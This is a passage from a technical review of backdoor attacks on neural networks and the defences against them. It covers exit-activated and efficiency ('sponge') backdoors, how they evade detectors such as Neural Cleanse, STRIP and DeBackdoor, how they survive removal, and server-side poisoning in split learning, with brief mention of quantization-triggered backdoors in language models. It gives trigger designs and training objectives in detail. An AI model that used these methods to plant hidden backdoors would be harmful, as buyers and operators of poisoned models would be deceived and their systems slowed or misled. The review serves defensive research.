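In a released model, f is the final layer's prediction. The search looks for a pattern that moves 99% of images to the target label, but the attacker's checkerboard moves almost none at that layer. The search therefore has to find some other pattern for the target label, as it does for every other label.

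The index of 1.998 is just below the threshold of 2, but that probably isn't evidence of a backdoor. GTSRB has 43 labels. If candidate sizes were independent and normally distributed, a clean network would have at least one label above 2 on the small side about 63% of the time. Real sizes don't follow that distribution exactly, so this is only a rough guide, but it means a repeat run could easily have ended above 2 by chance. Dong and colleagues report neither repeat runs nor the indices of the original clean networks.

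They skipped Tiny ImageNet because testing one model would have taken 8 GPU-days, or nearly an hour for each of the 200 labels. They estimated this at 50 times the GPU time needed to train the model. Wang, Yao and colleagues needed about 15 seconds per label for a small face-recognition network, and at most 17 days for larger networks with 2,622 labels, or about 9 minutes per label. Wang, Yao and colleagues also describe a faster scheme that stops every search early and finishes only the 100 most suspicious labels plus 100 random ones, which cut the time for 1,283 labels by 75%. With 200 labels it would save nothing unless the tester finished fewer labels of both kinds, but the Tiny ImageNet test still looks feasible.

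### DF-TND: a search inside the last hidden layer

DF-TND is for a tester who has the network's weights but no data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, start from images of random noise and search for a small pattern that strongly activates the penultimate layer, the last one before the label scores:

maximise Σ w_i r_i(x') − λ|m|

Here r_i(x') is the i-th output of that layer for a noise image with the pattern added. The search also chooses the weights w_i, which add up to 1, so it can concentrate on the few outputs most closely tied to a backdoor. The detector then measures the average rise in each label's score over many starting images. In a backdoored network, the strongest activations usually lead to the target label. In one example, the target label's score rose by at least 600, while no label's score in a clean network rose by more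 than 10.

Dong and colleagues used noise images and a threshold of 100. The highest score among their twelve released models was 36.63, for ResNet-56 on GTSRB. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that any threshold from 55 to 400 worked well, and any threshold in that range would have given the same result here. The CIFAR-10 scores, from 2.30 to 9.51, look like those of the clean example. The GTSRB scores are higher, from 14.57 to 36.63, but without scores for the original networks it's hard to say whether the backdoor raised them.

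DF-TND examines the penultimate layer, which is the wrong layer for this attack because the released model has already recovered the true class of most triggered images by that point. The detector also gets worse as a backdoor gets weaker. Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured its AUC, the chance that it gives a random backdoored network a higher score than a random clean one. The AUC was 0.99 when the average ASR was 99%, but 0.70 when the ASR was 30%. Guessing would give 0.50. The released models' ASR was far below 30%.

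### STRIP: a check on each input

STRIP is a triggered-input detector. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, blend each incoming image with, say, 100 other images and look at the predictions for the blends. A clean picture of a ship gets varied or uncertain answers once dogs and trucks are mixed into it. A picture with the trigger keeps getting the target label whatever they mix in. The score is the average entropy over the N blends:

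H = (1/N) Σ_n (−Σ_i p_{n,i} log₂ p_{n,i})

where p_{n,i} is the probability of label i for blend n. The system rejects an image if H is too low. The operator can set the limit using clean images alone. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, clean images had a mean H of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. To reject 1% of clean images, a normal distribution puts the limit at 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 = 0.27, and Gao and colleagues used 0.28. Every triggered image had an H below one hundred-millionth, so the detector missed none of them.

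Dong and colleagues write that STRIP assumes a tester who knows the trigger. They misread the method, since Gao and colleagues assume the defender has no triggered images and use such images only to measure performance. But the misreading makes the test more generous to the detector. Dong and colleagues ran 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images through each released model, and the triggered images did not show the low entropy that STRIP uses to detect them. Some had higher entropy than the clean images. That makes sense, because the final layer doesn't follow the trigger, and the patch makes an already confusing blend of images harder to classify.

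The result is weak evidence of how STRIP would perform in use, because nobody sends triggered images to a model in a marketplace. STRIP belongs in the running system, where the network is the converted model and the early exits do follow the trigger. Dong and colleagues didn't test it there. Blended copies of a triggered image might all leave early with the target label, which would give STRIP the signal it needs, or blending might make the trigger too faint for the copies to pass the exit threshold.

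The time the check takes could also be a problem. Gao and colleagues found that ten blends were enough for a traffic-sign network, and the check took 6.1 ms on a GPU, compared with 4.6 ms for the classification itself. A small device that has to process the blends one after another could lose much of the time that early exits save.

### Would the same detectors catch an ordinary backdoor?

Evading a detector is only impressive if the detector would have caught an ordinary backdoor in the same network. Dong and colleagues report no such comparison. Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, give detection rates for ordinary backdoors with patch triggers, taken mostly from the paper on an earlier detector called FreeEagle. Two of their settings come close to Dong and colleagues' experiments. Each cell shows the share of backdoored networks that the detector caught, then the share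 of clean networks that it wrongly flagged:

| Detector | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | GoogLeNet, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 90% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| STRIP | 89% / 4% | 97% / 1% |
| DF-TND | 0% / 2% | 23% / 5% |
| FreeEagle | 98% / 3% | 99% / 3% |
| DeBackdoor | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

If these figures are right, DF-TND misses even an ordinary backdoor in VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, so evading it there doesn't show that an attack is hard to detect. The Neural Cleanse and STRIP results would be better evidence.

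However, the figures depend a lot on who does the testing. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse on ten backdoored and ten clean VGG-16 networks for CIFAR-10. It flagged six of the backdoored networks and five of the clean ones, which is close to chance. Their own detector, DF-TND, had a near-perfect AUC on the same dataset. The best evidence that the released models hide their backdoor is the direct measurement with the correct trigger, because it doesn't depend on how anyone tuned a detector.

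### Removing the backdoor before conversion

Marketplaces may leave removal to the buyer, so Dong and colleagues tested two methods that a careful victim might try before adding exits.

Fine-tuning simply continues the training on clean images, here for 20 passes. Unlearning alternates between an attack and a repair. It searches for a pattern that makes the network misclassify images, then changes the weights so that the pattern no longer works. In outline, it solves

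min over weights θ, max over patterns δ, of Σ ℓ(y, f_θ(x with δ))

where y is now the correct label. Dong and colleagues ran unlearning for 5 passes. They also tried 100 passes on the three smaller datasets and report similar results.

The table compares the ASR after each removal method with the ASR without removal. The figures after removal must come from converted models, since the released models' ASR was already close to zero. Dong and colleagues don't give the position of the first exit in these tests, so the column without removal shows the range over all the positions they tried.

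| Backbone and dataset | No removal | After unlearning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 80.1–84.6% | 83.6% | 81.3% |
| ResNet-56, SVHN | 94.8–98.4% | 99.9% | 97.1% |
| ResNet-56, GTSRB | 85.4–93.4% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| ResNet-56, Tiny ImageNet | 87.1–87.2% | 66.6% | 76.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 77.9–95.9% | 91.3% | 97.9% |
| VGG-16, SVHN | 98.4–99.9% | 63.2% | 99.0% |
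| VGG-16, GTSRB | 90.5–94.7% | 78.8% | 99.5% |
| VGG-16, Tiny ImageNet | 92.7–93.1% | 60.3% | 96.2% |
| MobileNet, CIFAR-10 | 57.8–79.3% | 88.0% | 78.7% |
| MobileNet, SVHN | 40.5–99.1% | 85.8% | 76.8% |
| MobileNet, GTSRB | 52.3–64.2% | 46.8% | 56.4% |
| MobileNet, Tiny ImageNet | 41.1–99.8% | 98.0% | 53.1% |

Fine-tuning did very little to remove the backdoor. Only ResNet-56 on Tiny ImageNet ended up below its original range, and VGG-16 ended up above its range on three datasets. This would be expected if fine-tuning only optimizes for correct answers at the final layer. The released model already classifies clean images well there, so the training would change the shallow layers very little.

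Dong and colleagues correctly conclude that unlearning fails to remove the backdoor, but their summary understates how much unlearning weakened it. In six of the twelve cases, unlearning pushed the ASR below the original range, and for VGG-16 on SVHN and Tiny ImageNet, the drop was more than 30 points. This may be because unlearning looks for patterns that cause any kind of mistake, and the trigger causes some at the final layer. The figures don't clearly support this explanation, though. The trigger reduced accuracy least for VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, yet unlearning weakened that backdoor more than almost any other.

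The clean accuracy after unlearning is also strange. MobileNet's top-five accuracy on Tiny ImageNet rose from 58.2% to 74.7%, which is 13 points higher than the original network's accuracy before the backdoor was added. Dong and colleagues attribute the gains to using part of the test set for unlearning and the rest to measure accuracy. Whatever the reason, unlearning evidently changed this network a great deal, but the ASR was still 98.0%.

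The tests did not cover removal after conversion. The victim could then run the unlearning search on the outputs of every exit, where the trigger has most of its effect. The victim could also train the backbone and exits together on clean data, as many designers of multi-exit networks already do to improve accuracy. Either approach would act directly on the layers that carry the backdoor.

### Scanning the converted model

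Dong and colleagues ran the detectors, like the removal methods, only on the released model, not on the converted one. Their experiments show that scanning before conversion is too early, but leave open whether a detector could find the backdoor afterward.

A tester could also run Neural Cleanse on the exits by replacing f with the prediction at each exit. With six exits, a final layer and ten labels, that makes 70 searches instead of 10. At the exits, a patch of 49 pixels sends most images to the target label, so the search should find a small candidate trigger for that label. A quick experiment would show whether that candidate stands out. It might not, because exits on shallow layers could be so easy to fool that every label has a small candidate, which would keep the anomaly index low.

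A marketplace could test a model before any buyer converts it by attaching its own exits, training them on clean images and scanning the result. If the backdoor works with whatever exits a victim trains, which is what makes the attack practical, it should also work with the marketplace's exits, and a tester who knows to scan them would detect it. Dong and colleagues suggest that future defences should be able to detect poisoning at any layer.

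### Other backdoors that become active after a scan

Compression provides separate evidence that a scan before adaptation can miss a backdoor. Dong and colleagues describe several examples earlier than their own. Phan, Xie and colleagues (2022) built a backdoor that activates only after pruning. Tian, Suya and colleagues (2022), in *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, showed that a plain white square works as a trigger in compressed models. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021) targeted the quantization tools in commercial frameworks such as TensorFlow. The 2026 quantization experiments in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* and *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* follow the same pattern.

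Fine-tuning can also activate a backdoor. *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024) describes one that stays dormant, even when the trigger is present, until the user fine-tunes the model on harmless data. The attacker hides the backdoor by retraining only some of the layers, which leaves the network in an unstable state that later training disrupts. A buyer who fine-tunes a model to remove a possible backdoor could therefore activate it.

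In *Dormant Neural Trojans*, Fu (2022) hides a backdoor that can be activated only by a particular change to the weights, which the attacker keeps secret. Fu reports that the dormant network evades leading detectors. To activate the backdoor, the attacker would need access to the stored weights after deployment, which is much harder than finding a victim who follows a standard conversion procedure.

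These attacks all support scanning the version of the model that will actually run. A team that adds exits, fine-tunes the network and then quantizes it should repeat the scan after quantization. None of the attacks shows how detectable an exit-activated backdoor is.

### What newer scanners could add

DeBackdoor works without access to a network's weights or layers. It tries a candidate trigger on a few clean images, makes a small random change, and usually keeps the change if the trigger gets better. Early on it also accepts some changes for the worse, so that it doesn't get stuck. This method is called simulated annealing. Counting successful misclassifications would be too coarse a guide, because a slightly better trigger often doesn't change any labels. Popovic and colleagues therefore give each image a smooth score of

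1 / (1 + e^(−λδ))

where δ is the target label's probability minus the highest probability of any other label, and λ controls how sharply the score rises. They average the scores and normally flag a network if the best trigger gets more than 95%. In their tests a scan took about a minute per label on one GPU, and it detected nearly all of the eight kinds of attack they tried.

DeBackdoor assumes that a backdoored model must have a trigger with a high ASR. It says that attackers can't easily break this assumption because it is a core principle of all backdoor attacks. But the released models in Dong and colleagues' experiments break it, so DeBackdoor would very probably classify them as clean.

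The converted models are a better target. DeBackdoor needs only a network's outputs, so it could run on a multi-exit network without changes to either. The 95% threshold might be too high, since many converted models had a lower ASR than that with the attacker's own trigger. There seems to be room to lower it, because when Popovic and colleagues searched clean CIFAR-10 networks for one kind of trigger, the best candidates had an average ASR of only 28.8%. DeBackdoor's search might also find a stronger trigger than the attacker's.

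FreeEagle needs access to the network's layers because it constructs artificial intermediate outputs for each label and checks them for anomalies. This helps it detect some backdoors that other detectors miss. When the triggers were ordinary features of a scene, such as a green meadow behind a ram, FreeEagle detected 62% of the backdoored networks and Neural Cleanse detected none. Its ability to detect tampering in the shallow layers probably depends on which layer it starts from. If it evaluates intermediate outputs by the network's final answer, the deeper layers could mask the tampering from FreeEagle too.

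*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) scans the weights of fine-tuned language models instead of testing their outputs. It flags a model if it scores higher than every clean model set aside for comparison. An adjusted version of the score flagged none of six clean models and caught every backdoored model in a run with 50 suspects. In principle, this suits a dormant backdoor, which must be in the weights even when it doesn't affect the outputs. However, the scan needs comparable clean models, and a tester may not have any for a network that the attacker trained privately. For the Qwen language model, the threshold was based on a single clean model.

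As of October 2026, no published study appears to have tested DeBackdoor, FreeEagle or this weight scan on an exit-activated backdoor, before or after conversion.

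## Efficiency experiments: backdoors that prevent early exit

An efficiency backdoor uses its trigger to slow a multi-exit network down rather than to cause wrong predictions. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Dark Side of Dynamic Routing Neural Networks*, built one called EfficFrog, which they describe as the first of its kind.

EfficFrog needs a more powerful attacker than the exit-activated backdoor does. The attacker trains the whole multi-exit network, including the exits, and the victim receives the trained model. The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) lists EfficFrog among the attacks that need only partial control of training. That doesn't fit the method, because the attacker has to change the training objective as well as some of the images. Chen and colleagues themselves assume control of the entire training process.

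### How EfficFrog keeps the exits unsure

To keep triggered inputs below the exit threshold, the attacker trains the exits to spread their probability evenly over all labels when the trigger is present. With ten classes, each label then gets 0.1, which is the lowest possible maximum for ten probabilities that add up to 1. A threshold of 0.1 would therefore let every input leave at the first exit. Any useful threshold is higher, and an even distribution never reaches it. With the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, the lowest possible confidence is 0.005. The same method works on exits that use entropy, because an even distribution has the highest possible entropy.

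The attacker starts from a clean multi-exit network and works in two steps:

1. Keep the weights fixed and search for a pattern that already makes the exits less sure. The pattern sits in the bottom left corner, in a square of 5 × 5 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 8 × 8 for Tiny ImageNet, and a penalty limits how strongly it changes the image.
2. Keep the pattern fixed and retrain the network, with the pattern added to 5%, 10% or 15% of the training inputs.

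The retraining minimises two terms. The first is the usual cross-entropy at every exit on clean images, which is meant to keep both accuracy and early exits normal. The second is

L_slow = Σ d_i · ‖F_i(x') − U‖, for i from 1 to N − 1

F_i(x') is the list of label probabilities at exit i for a triggered image, U is the uniform distribution, and the bars are the distance between them. With ten labels, the distance is 0.85 if one label has a probability of 0.91 and the others 0.01 each, and 0 if all ten have 0.1. N is the final layer, which the sum leaves out.

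The weight d_i is the share of the network's depth that remains after exit i. An exit at 15% of the depth gets a weight of 0.85, and one at 90% gets 0.1. Earlier exits get larger weights because computation stops at the first confident exit.

In practice the exits produce a nearly even distribution. Chen and colleagues found that the top confidence on triggered images was mostly between 0.9 and 1.0 in the clean networks and between 0.2 and 0.4 in the backdoored ones, which is too low to meet a threshold of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.2 or 0.3, many triggered inputs would probably still exit early, but few operators would accept the loss of accuracy that such a low threshold causes.

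### How much computation the trigger added

Chen and colleagues tested VGG-19, MobileNet and ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. They trained each multi-exit network once with the exits trained separately and once with what appears to be Kaya and colleagues' joint training. Combined with three poisoning rates and 16 thresholds from 0.2 to 0.95, this gives the 576 settings they report. Changing a threshold requires no new training, so these settings come from only 36 combinations of network, dataset, training method and poisoning rate.

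They measured computation by the number of blocks an input passes through, where a block is the part of the network between two consecutive exits, and set the threshold at 0.5. For comparison, they planted two ordinary backdoors, BadNets and TrojanNN, which are designed to make a network predict a wrong label. The table shows the average number of blocks per triggered input in the networks with separately trained exits. Each range spans the results for the three shares of triggered data.

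| Backbone | CIFAR-10, ordinary backdoors | CIFAR-10, EfficFrog | Tiny ImageNet, ordinary backdoors | Tiny ImageNet, EfficFrog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 1.02–1.08 | 3.42–4.10 | 1.07–1.13 | 3.94–4.32 |
| MobileNet | 1.01–1.07 | 2.92–3.74 | 1.03–1.08 | 3.25–3.88 |
| ResNet-56 | 1.04–1.09 | 4.04–4.48 | 1.04–1.09 | 4.01–4.56 |

The effect is large in every row. Chen and colleagues report more than a threefold slowdown, which is about right relative to ordinary backdoors. An operator would care more about the comparison with a clean network. Before the attack, the networks used between 1.17 and 1.80 blocks per input on CIFAR-10. EfficFrog multiplied that number by 2.2 to 3.2, assuming both measurements used the same threshold.

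The networks trained the second way gave similar results, from 3.20 to 4.21 blocks. However, all 18 Tiny ImageNet values for BadNets and TrojanNN match to two decimals across the two training methods. Separate training runs are unlikely to produce that, so somebody probably copied one set of values into both tables. The CIFAR-10 results look more reliable.

A second measure, the efficiency score, shows a milder effect. *A Panda?* introduced this score for multi-exit networks. It is the area under a curve that plots the share of inputs that have exited by the time the network has done a given share of its full computation. This area roughly equals 1 minus the average share of the full computation that an input uses. The score is about 0.9 if every input exits after a tenth of the computation and close to 0 if none exits early.

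EfficFrog lowered the score on triggered inputs to between 0.49 and 0.68, while the ordinary backdoors left it at 0.91 to 0.93. A triggered input therefore used between a third and a half of the full computation, several times more than with the ordinary backdoors. The two measures give conflicting results for the effect of adding poisoned data. For VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, raising the share of poisoned data from 5% to 15% increased the computation from 3.42 to 4.10 blocks, but the score rose from 0.55 to 0.56, which would mean slightly less computation. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy.

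Training a CIFAR-10 network with only 100 triggered images had a small effect, raising the average number of blocks run by 17% to 31%. Searching for a good trigger in the first step helped most for MobileNet with separately trained exits, where it raised the average from 2.45 to 3.51 blocks with 10% triggered data. With the other training method the search made little difference, and in 5 of 18 cases the attack slowed the network more without it.

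Chen and colleagues also attacked RANet, a network that first processes a low-resolution copy of the image and moves to higher resolutions only if its confidence is low. RANet used 3.56 to 3.99 blocks on triggered CIFAR-10 images, compared with about 1.2 under the ordinary backdoors. This is expected, since RANet relies on the same kind of confidence test.

### Why ordinary backdoors leave the cost low

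A network with a BadNets or TrojanNN backdoor assigns the target label to triggered inputs with high confidence, often at the first exit, and the computation stops there. On CIFAR-10, triggered inputs required less computation in these backdoored networks than inputs to the clean network did.

Attacks that alter only the network's inputs show the same pattern. In *A Panda?*, one attack designed to cause wrong answers at all exits cut the accuracy of a multi-exit ResNet-56 from 87% to 1%. It also raised the efficiency score from 0.52 to 0.82, which means the network became faster. There are exceptions, such as an attack aimed only at the final layer of VGG-16, which lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.55.

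The exit-activated backdoor also depends on confident early exits, so it probably makes the model process triggered inputs faster. An operator who monitors only for slowdowns would miss this backdoor, and one who monitors only accuracy could miss EfficFrog.

### How well the backdoor hides

To check whether a buyer would notice the backdoor, Chen and colleagues plotted each network's accuracy against the amount of computation it used and measured the distance between the curves. On clean images, the curves of the clean and backdoored networks were 0.07 to 0.23 apart. With the trigger present, they were 0.54 to 1.70 apart, or about seven to nine times as far. This is good evidence that the backdoor has little effect without its trigger, although a loss in percentage points would be more useful to a buyer than a distance between curves.

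They also report the Hausdorff distance and write that a higher value means more similar curves, though it normally means less similar ones. Their clean curves have the higher values, so either they inverted the measure or this result contradicts the result from the first distance.

The main paper states that two existing defences failed to stop EfficFrog, but the supplementary experiments cover only STRIP. The entropy of clean and triggered images overlapped so much that STRIP could hardly tell them apart. STRIP was a poor choice because it flags unusually certain predictions, and EfficFrog makes predictions uncertain. A better test would look for inputs that travel unusually deep into the network. Hard clean images do so too, so a single late exit does not prove an attack, but a camera whose images suddenly all exit late would be more suspicious.

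It is unclear whether EfficFrog would still work if the buyer replaced the exits with newly trained ones. The attack alters the backbone as well as the exits, so some of the effect might remain. An attacker could also use Dong and colleagues' surrogate exits to train the shallow layers to produce outputs between the classes, where any exit would have low confidence. As of October 2026, no one seems to have published an experiment on this.

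### Rain as a trigger, and a backdoor for ordinary networks

*Sponge Attack Against Multi-Exit Networks with Data Poisoning* (Huang, Pang and colleagues, 2024) presents a later backdoor against early exits, which Brachemi Meftah and colleagues describe in their survey. The attacker again controls the whole training process and trains the exits to be uncertain, this time by maximising their entropy on triggered images. The datasets were CIFAR-100, GTSRB and STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes.

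The choice of trigger is new. One version uses a small patch, and another uses simulated rain. Rain is relevant to edge devices because it can occur without anyone placing it. A roadside camera with this backdoor could slow down in every shower, and the operator might blame the weather. But the attacker can't choose when it rains, and real rain may differ from the simulation. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, describe what seems to be the same attack and add that it also increases the computation each layer needs. Neither survey gives figures for the slowdown.

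A network without early exits can also carry an efficiency backdoor, but it can lose much less efficiency. *Energy Backdoor Attack to Deep Neural Networks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) targets special-purpose chips that skip multiplications by zero. Many layers set negative values to zero, so these chips can skip a good part of the work. The backdoor makes more values non-zero when the trigger is present.

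Counting non-zero values directly is no use for training, because the count doesn't change smoothly. The attackers therefore replace each value a by

a² / (a² + ε), with ε = 0.0001

This is 0 for a = 0, 0.5 for a = 0.01 and 0.99 for a = 0.1, so the sum over a layer is close to the true count. Training has two phases. First, the network learns an extra class for triggered images, which forces it to tell them apart from clean ones. Then the attackers delete that class and retrain the network to give triggered images their correct labels, while keeping the energy terms.

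The trigger increased the estimated energy use only slightly. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it rose from 50.39 mJ to 50.98 mJ per image, or 1.2%. The increases for the other three combinations of network and dataset were between 1.1% and 1.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, the backdoored MobileNet-V2 used more energy on clean images than the original network did, and the trigger cut its accuracy from 69.4% to 60.7%, so the attack was not particularly well hidden either.

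The figures are low because the target, ResNet-18, already used 86% of the energy that it would need with no skipping, so even a perfect attack could add only about 16%. But in a multi-exit network, most clean inputs use a small part of the computation, and the attacker can make them use several times as much.

### What a phone test shows, and what it leaves open about a server

Chen and colleagues installed a backdoored network on a Samsung Galaxy S9+ and ran up to 1,000 classifications, once with clean images and once with triggered ones. The battery drained faster with the triggered images. This shows that the extra blocks use more energy on a real device, which doesn't necessarily follow from a count of operations.

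The test is less informative about how much energy the attack uses. One per cent of that phone's battery is roughly 485 joules, so a drop of one percentage point over 1,000 images means about half a joule per image. The screen and other software can use energy on that scale. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues point out in their survey that battery measurements need tight control of the test environment, but Chen and colleagues report neither such controls nor repeat runs.

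They also didn't report response times on the phone. When the whole network runs on one device, a triggered input can never take longer than a pass through all the layers and exits. An app designed to allow for that time would miss no deadlines, but the phone's battery would still run down sooner.

A shared server is a different matter, since the images wait in a queue. Take an invented server that can process 100 images per second. Its cameras record 200 images per second and normally send it 40% of them, which makes 80. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time at the server, including the wait, is

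1 / (capacity − arrivals) = 1 / (100 − 80) = 0.05 seconds

If 10% of all images carry the trigger and all of these go to the server, arrivals rise to 0.9 × 80 + 20 = 92 per second and the average time rises to 0.125 seconds. If 20% carry the trigger, arrivals reach 104 per second, which is more than the server can process, so the queue grows until the server starts to drop requests. Clean images from other cameras wait in the same queue, so they are delayed or dropped too. On a server that can process 400 images per second, however, 10% triggered images would raise the average time only from 3.1 to 3.2 milliseconds.

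The same backdoor can therefore be harmless on one system and disable another. Gu, Gao and colleagues make this point about slowdown attacks in general. The damage depends on factors such as spare capacity, time limits and how the system handles late answers, which a multiplier measured on the model alone leaves out. They recommend measuring ordinary users' response times during an attack, including the slowest 5% and 1%, and the number of useful requests the server completes. None of the backdoor experiments took these measurements.

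A time limit like the one in UniExit would protect the queue, but the system would then have to use predictions from an exit that the attacker has trained to give low-confidence outputs, and those predictions would often be wrong.

### DeepSloth: a slowdown without a backdoor

DeepSloth, the attack in *A Panda?*, provides the closest thing to a device-and-server measurement. EfficFrog borrows its idea of pushing exits towards an even distribution, but DeepSloth does not modify the network. Instead, the attacker calculates a faint disturbance for each image and adds it before the image reaches the network, for example from inside a compromised camera. On CIFAR-10, the disturbance changes no pixel by more than 3% of the brightness range.

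DeepSloth reduced the efficiency score by 90% to 100% when the attacker had full knowledge of the network. A single disturbance reused across many images, which is closer to a backdoor trigger, reduced it by only 5% to 45%. EfficFrog's scores on triggered inputs were 25% to 47% lower than those under the ordinary backdoors. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different networks and thresholds, but it provides no evidence that a backdoor always slows a network more than a reusable disturbance does.

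The split test ran the first part of MSDNet, a network designed with early exits from the start, on a device and the rest in the cloud. As Gu, Gao and colleagues summarise it, DeepSloth sent 96% of CIFAR-10 images and 99.97% of Tiny ImageNet images to the cloud. Average latency rose from 0.5 ms to about 11 ms on CIFAR-10 and from 7.4 ms to about 11 ms on Tiny ImageNet.

That is 22 times the normal latency in one case and 1.5 times in the other. According to Gu, Gao and colleagues, the original paper's headline figure of 1.5 to 5 times compares the added latency with the roughly 2 ms the attacker spends on each image, rather than with the normal latency. The gap between 22 and 1.5 comes almost entirely from differences in normal latency, since the attacked systems ended up equally slow. EfficFrog would probably cause similar delays in such a system if it kept as many images from exiting on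 the device, but its trigger would not have to be calculated for each new image.

### Would DefQ stop a backdoor?

*DefQ* (2023), by Qiu and colleagues, is a defence against DeepSloth for edge systems. It coarsens each image by rounding before the image reaches the network, and is light enough to run in an ordinary camera sensor. Qiu and colleagues report that it removes the disturbance, restores the correct exit points and has little effect on clean images. They tuned it to DeepSloth. According to the survey by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues chose the rounding steps from a statistical analysis of DeepSloth images split into coarse and fine patterns of brightness. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues call it the only defence proposed so far against attacks of this type, and are unsure whether it works on any other attack.

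As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of DefQ against a backdoor. DefQ uses rounding, which works well against changes that are small at every pixel. If a camera rounds brightness to the nearest tenth, a pixel that DeepSloth has moved from 0.50 to 0.53 goes back to 0.5. A white patch on a dark background moves its pixels from near 0 to 1, and rounding does not undo that change. DefQ rounds patterns rather than single pixels, but a bold patch should survive that too, as should the simulated rain streaks in the attack by Huang and colleagues.

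The effect of rounding on EfficFrog is harder to predict. The attacker limits the strength of the trigger, so the pattern may be faint enough for rounding to damage it. The attacker could respond by also rounding the triggered images during training, so that the network learns to react to whatever is left of the pattern. DeepSloth's attacker doesn't have this option because they can't retrain the victim's network.

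## Split-learning experiments: backdoors planted by one party in training

The backdoor attackers described so far all held a complete network at some point before the victim used it. A participant in split learning sees only its own layers and data, plus whatever crosses the cut layer. Even so, both servers and clients have planted backdoors that work most of the time, usually by figuring out what the trigger or the target class looks like at the cut layer.

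### What each party holds and sends

Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek (2023), in *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning*, describe the basic procedure for several clients and one server:

1. A client runs some of its own images through the first layers and sends the cut layer's output to the server, together with the labels.
2. The server runs the remaining layers and computes the loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the labels.
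3. The server works backwards through its layers and adjusts their weights. It then sends the client a gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change with each number in the cut layer's output.
4. The client uses the gradient to adjust its own layers and passes them on to the next client.

Split learning has two common variants. *Dullahan* (Pu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) studies the first, in which the client also keeps the last few layers, so it can compute the loss without revealing any labels. In the second, vertical split learning, the clients hold different information about the same examples. *SecureSplit* (Dou, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one institution with income data and another with repayment records. In its image experiments, each client holds a different part of every image.

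| | Labels shared | Labels kept by the client | Vertical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client holds | Its own images and labels; the first layers | Its own images and labels; the first and last layers | Part of every example; its own first layers |
| Server holds | The remaining layers | The middle layers | The labels and the remaining layers |
| Client sends | Cut layer's output and labels | Output at the first cut; gradient at the second | Cut layer's output |
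| Server sends | Gradient | Output at the second cut; gradient at the first | Gradient |
| Who sees the labels | Both | Client only | Server only |

Distributed inference also splits a network between machines at a cut layer, but the network is already trained. No gradients or training labels cross the cut, so neither side can use the exchange to change the other's weights.

### A server that trains its own poisoned client

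Tajalli and colleagues tested whether a malicious server could plant a backdoor while all the clients were honest. The server secretly runs a surrogate client of its own, with the same architecture as the real ones. Half of the surrogate's images carry the trigger, a square of 8 × 8 random pixels, and have the target label. The server trains on a weighted sum of two losses:

L = α L_honest + (1 − α) L_surrogate

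A small α, such as 0.04, gives the poisoned data most of the weight.

The attack worked best on MNIST. With StripNet, a small convolutional network, ASR reached 100% when three clients each held only the first convolutional layer. StripNet's highest ASR was 78.6% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 78.7% on CIFAR-10. Most other settings on those two datasets gave a low ASR, often below the 10% expected from random guessing. The depth of the cut mattered a lot. With LeNet on MNIST, ASR was high in almost all cases when the client held one convolutional layer, but the attack failed completely when it held two.

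ASR also usually fell as the number of clients grew. However, the researchers divided the training data equally among the clients and the attacker, so each extra client left the attacker with fewer poisoned images. The results don't separate the effect of having more clients from the effect of having fewer poisoned images.

The server has little control over what the client's layers learn. In the notation used earlier for a layer's output, the client adjusts a weight in proportion to

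(gradient with respect to a_i) × φ'(z_i) × a_{i−1}

where z_i = w_i a_{i−1} + b_i and φ' is the slope of φ. The server influences the first factor, but the last one comes from the client's own clean images. Suppose that φ' is 1, and that a_{i−1} is 0.2 for a clean image and would be 1.0 with the trigger. If the server sends a gradient of 0.5, the adjustment is proportional to 0.1 rather than the 0.5 that a triggered image would produce. To make up for this, the server would have to multiply the gradient by 5, and it can't work out that number without seeing the client's input.

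The surrogate attack is also weak because L_surrogate doesn't depend on the honest client's output, so it adds nothing to the gradient that this client receives, assuming the server differentiates the sum in the usual way. The honest client's layers therefore never learn to respond to the trigger, and the attack can work only if they happen to let the trigger through to the server's poisoned layers. Tajalli and colleagues explain their MNIST results this way, and think that a few layers preserve the trigger because the digits are so simple. Even on MNIST, a 4 × 4 trigger achieved an ASR of at most 30%.

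They also tried placing an autoencoder between the client and server. They trained this network to convert clean intermediate outputs into triggered ones, and the server applied it to half of the incoming data. ASR stayed close to zero in most cases.

Finally, they froze all but the last layer of the MNIST network with 100% ASR and retrained that layer on clean data. ASR fell to 57.4% on MNIST and to 3.2% or less on two other datasets. Adding exits to a frozen backbone also means training new classifiers on old layers, so a backdoor planted this way might weaken when the network is converted to a multi-exit one.

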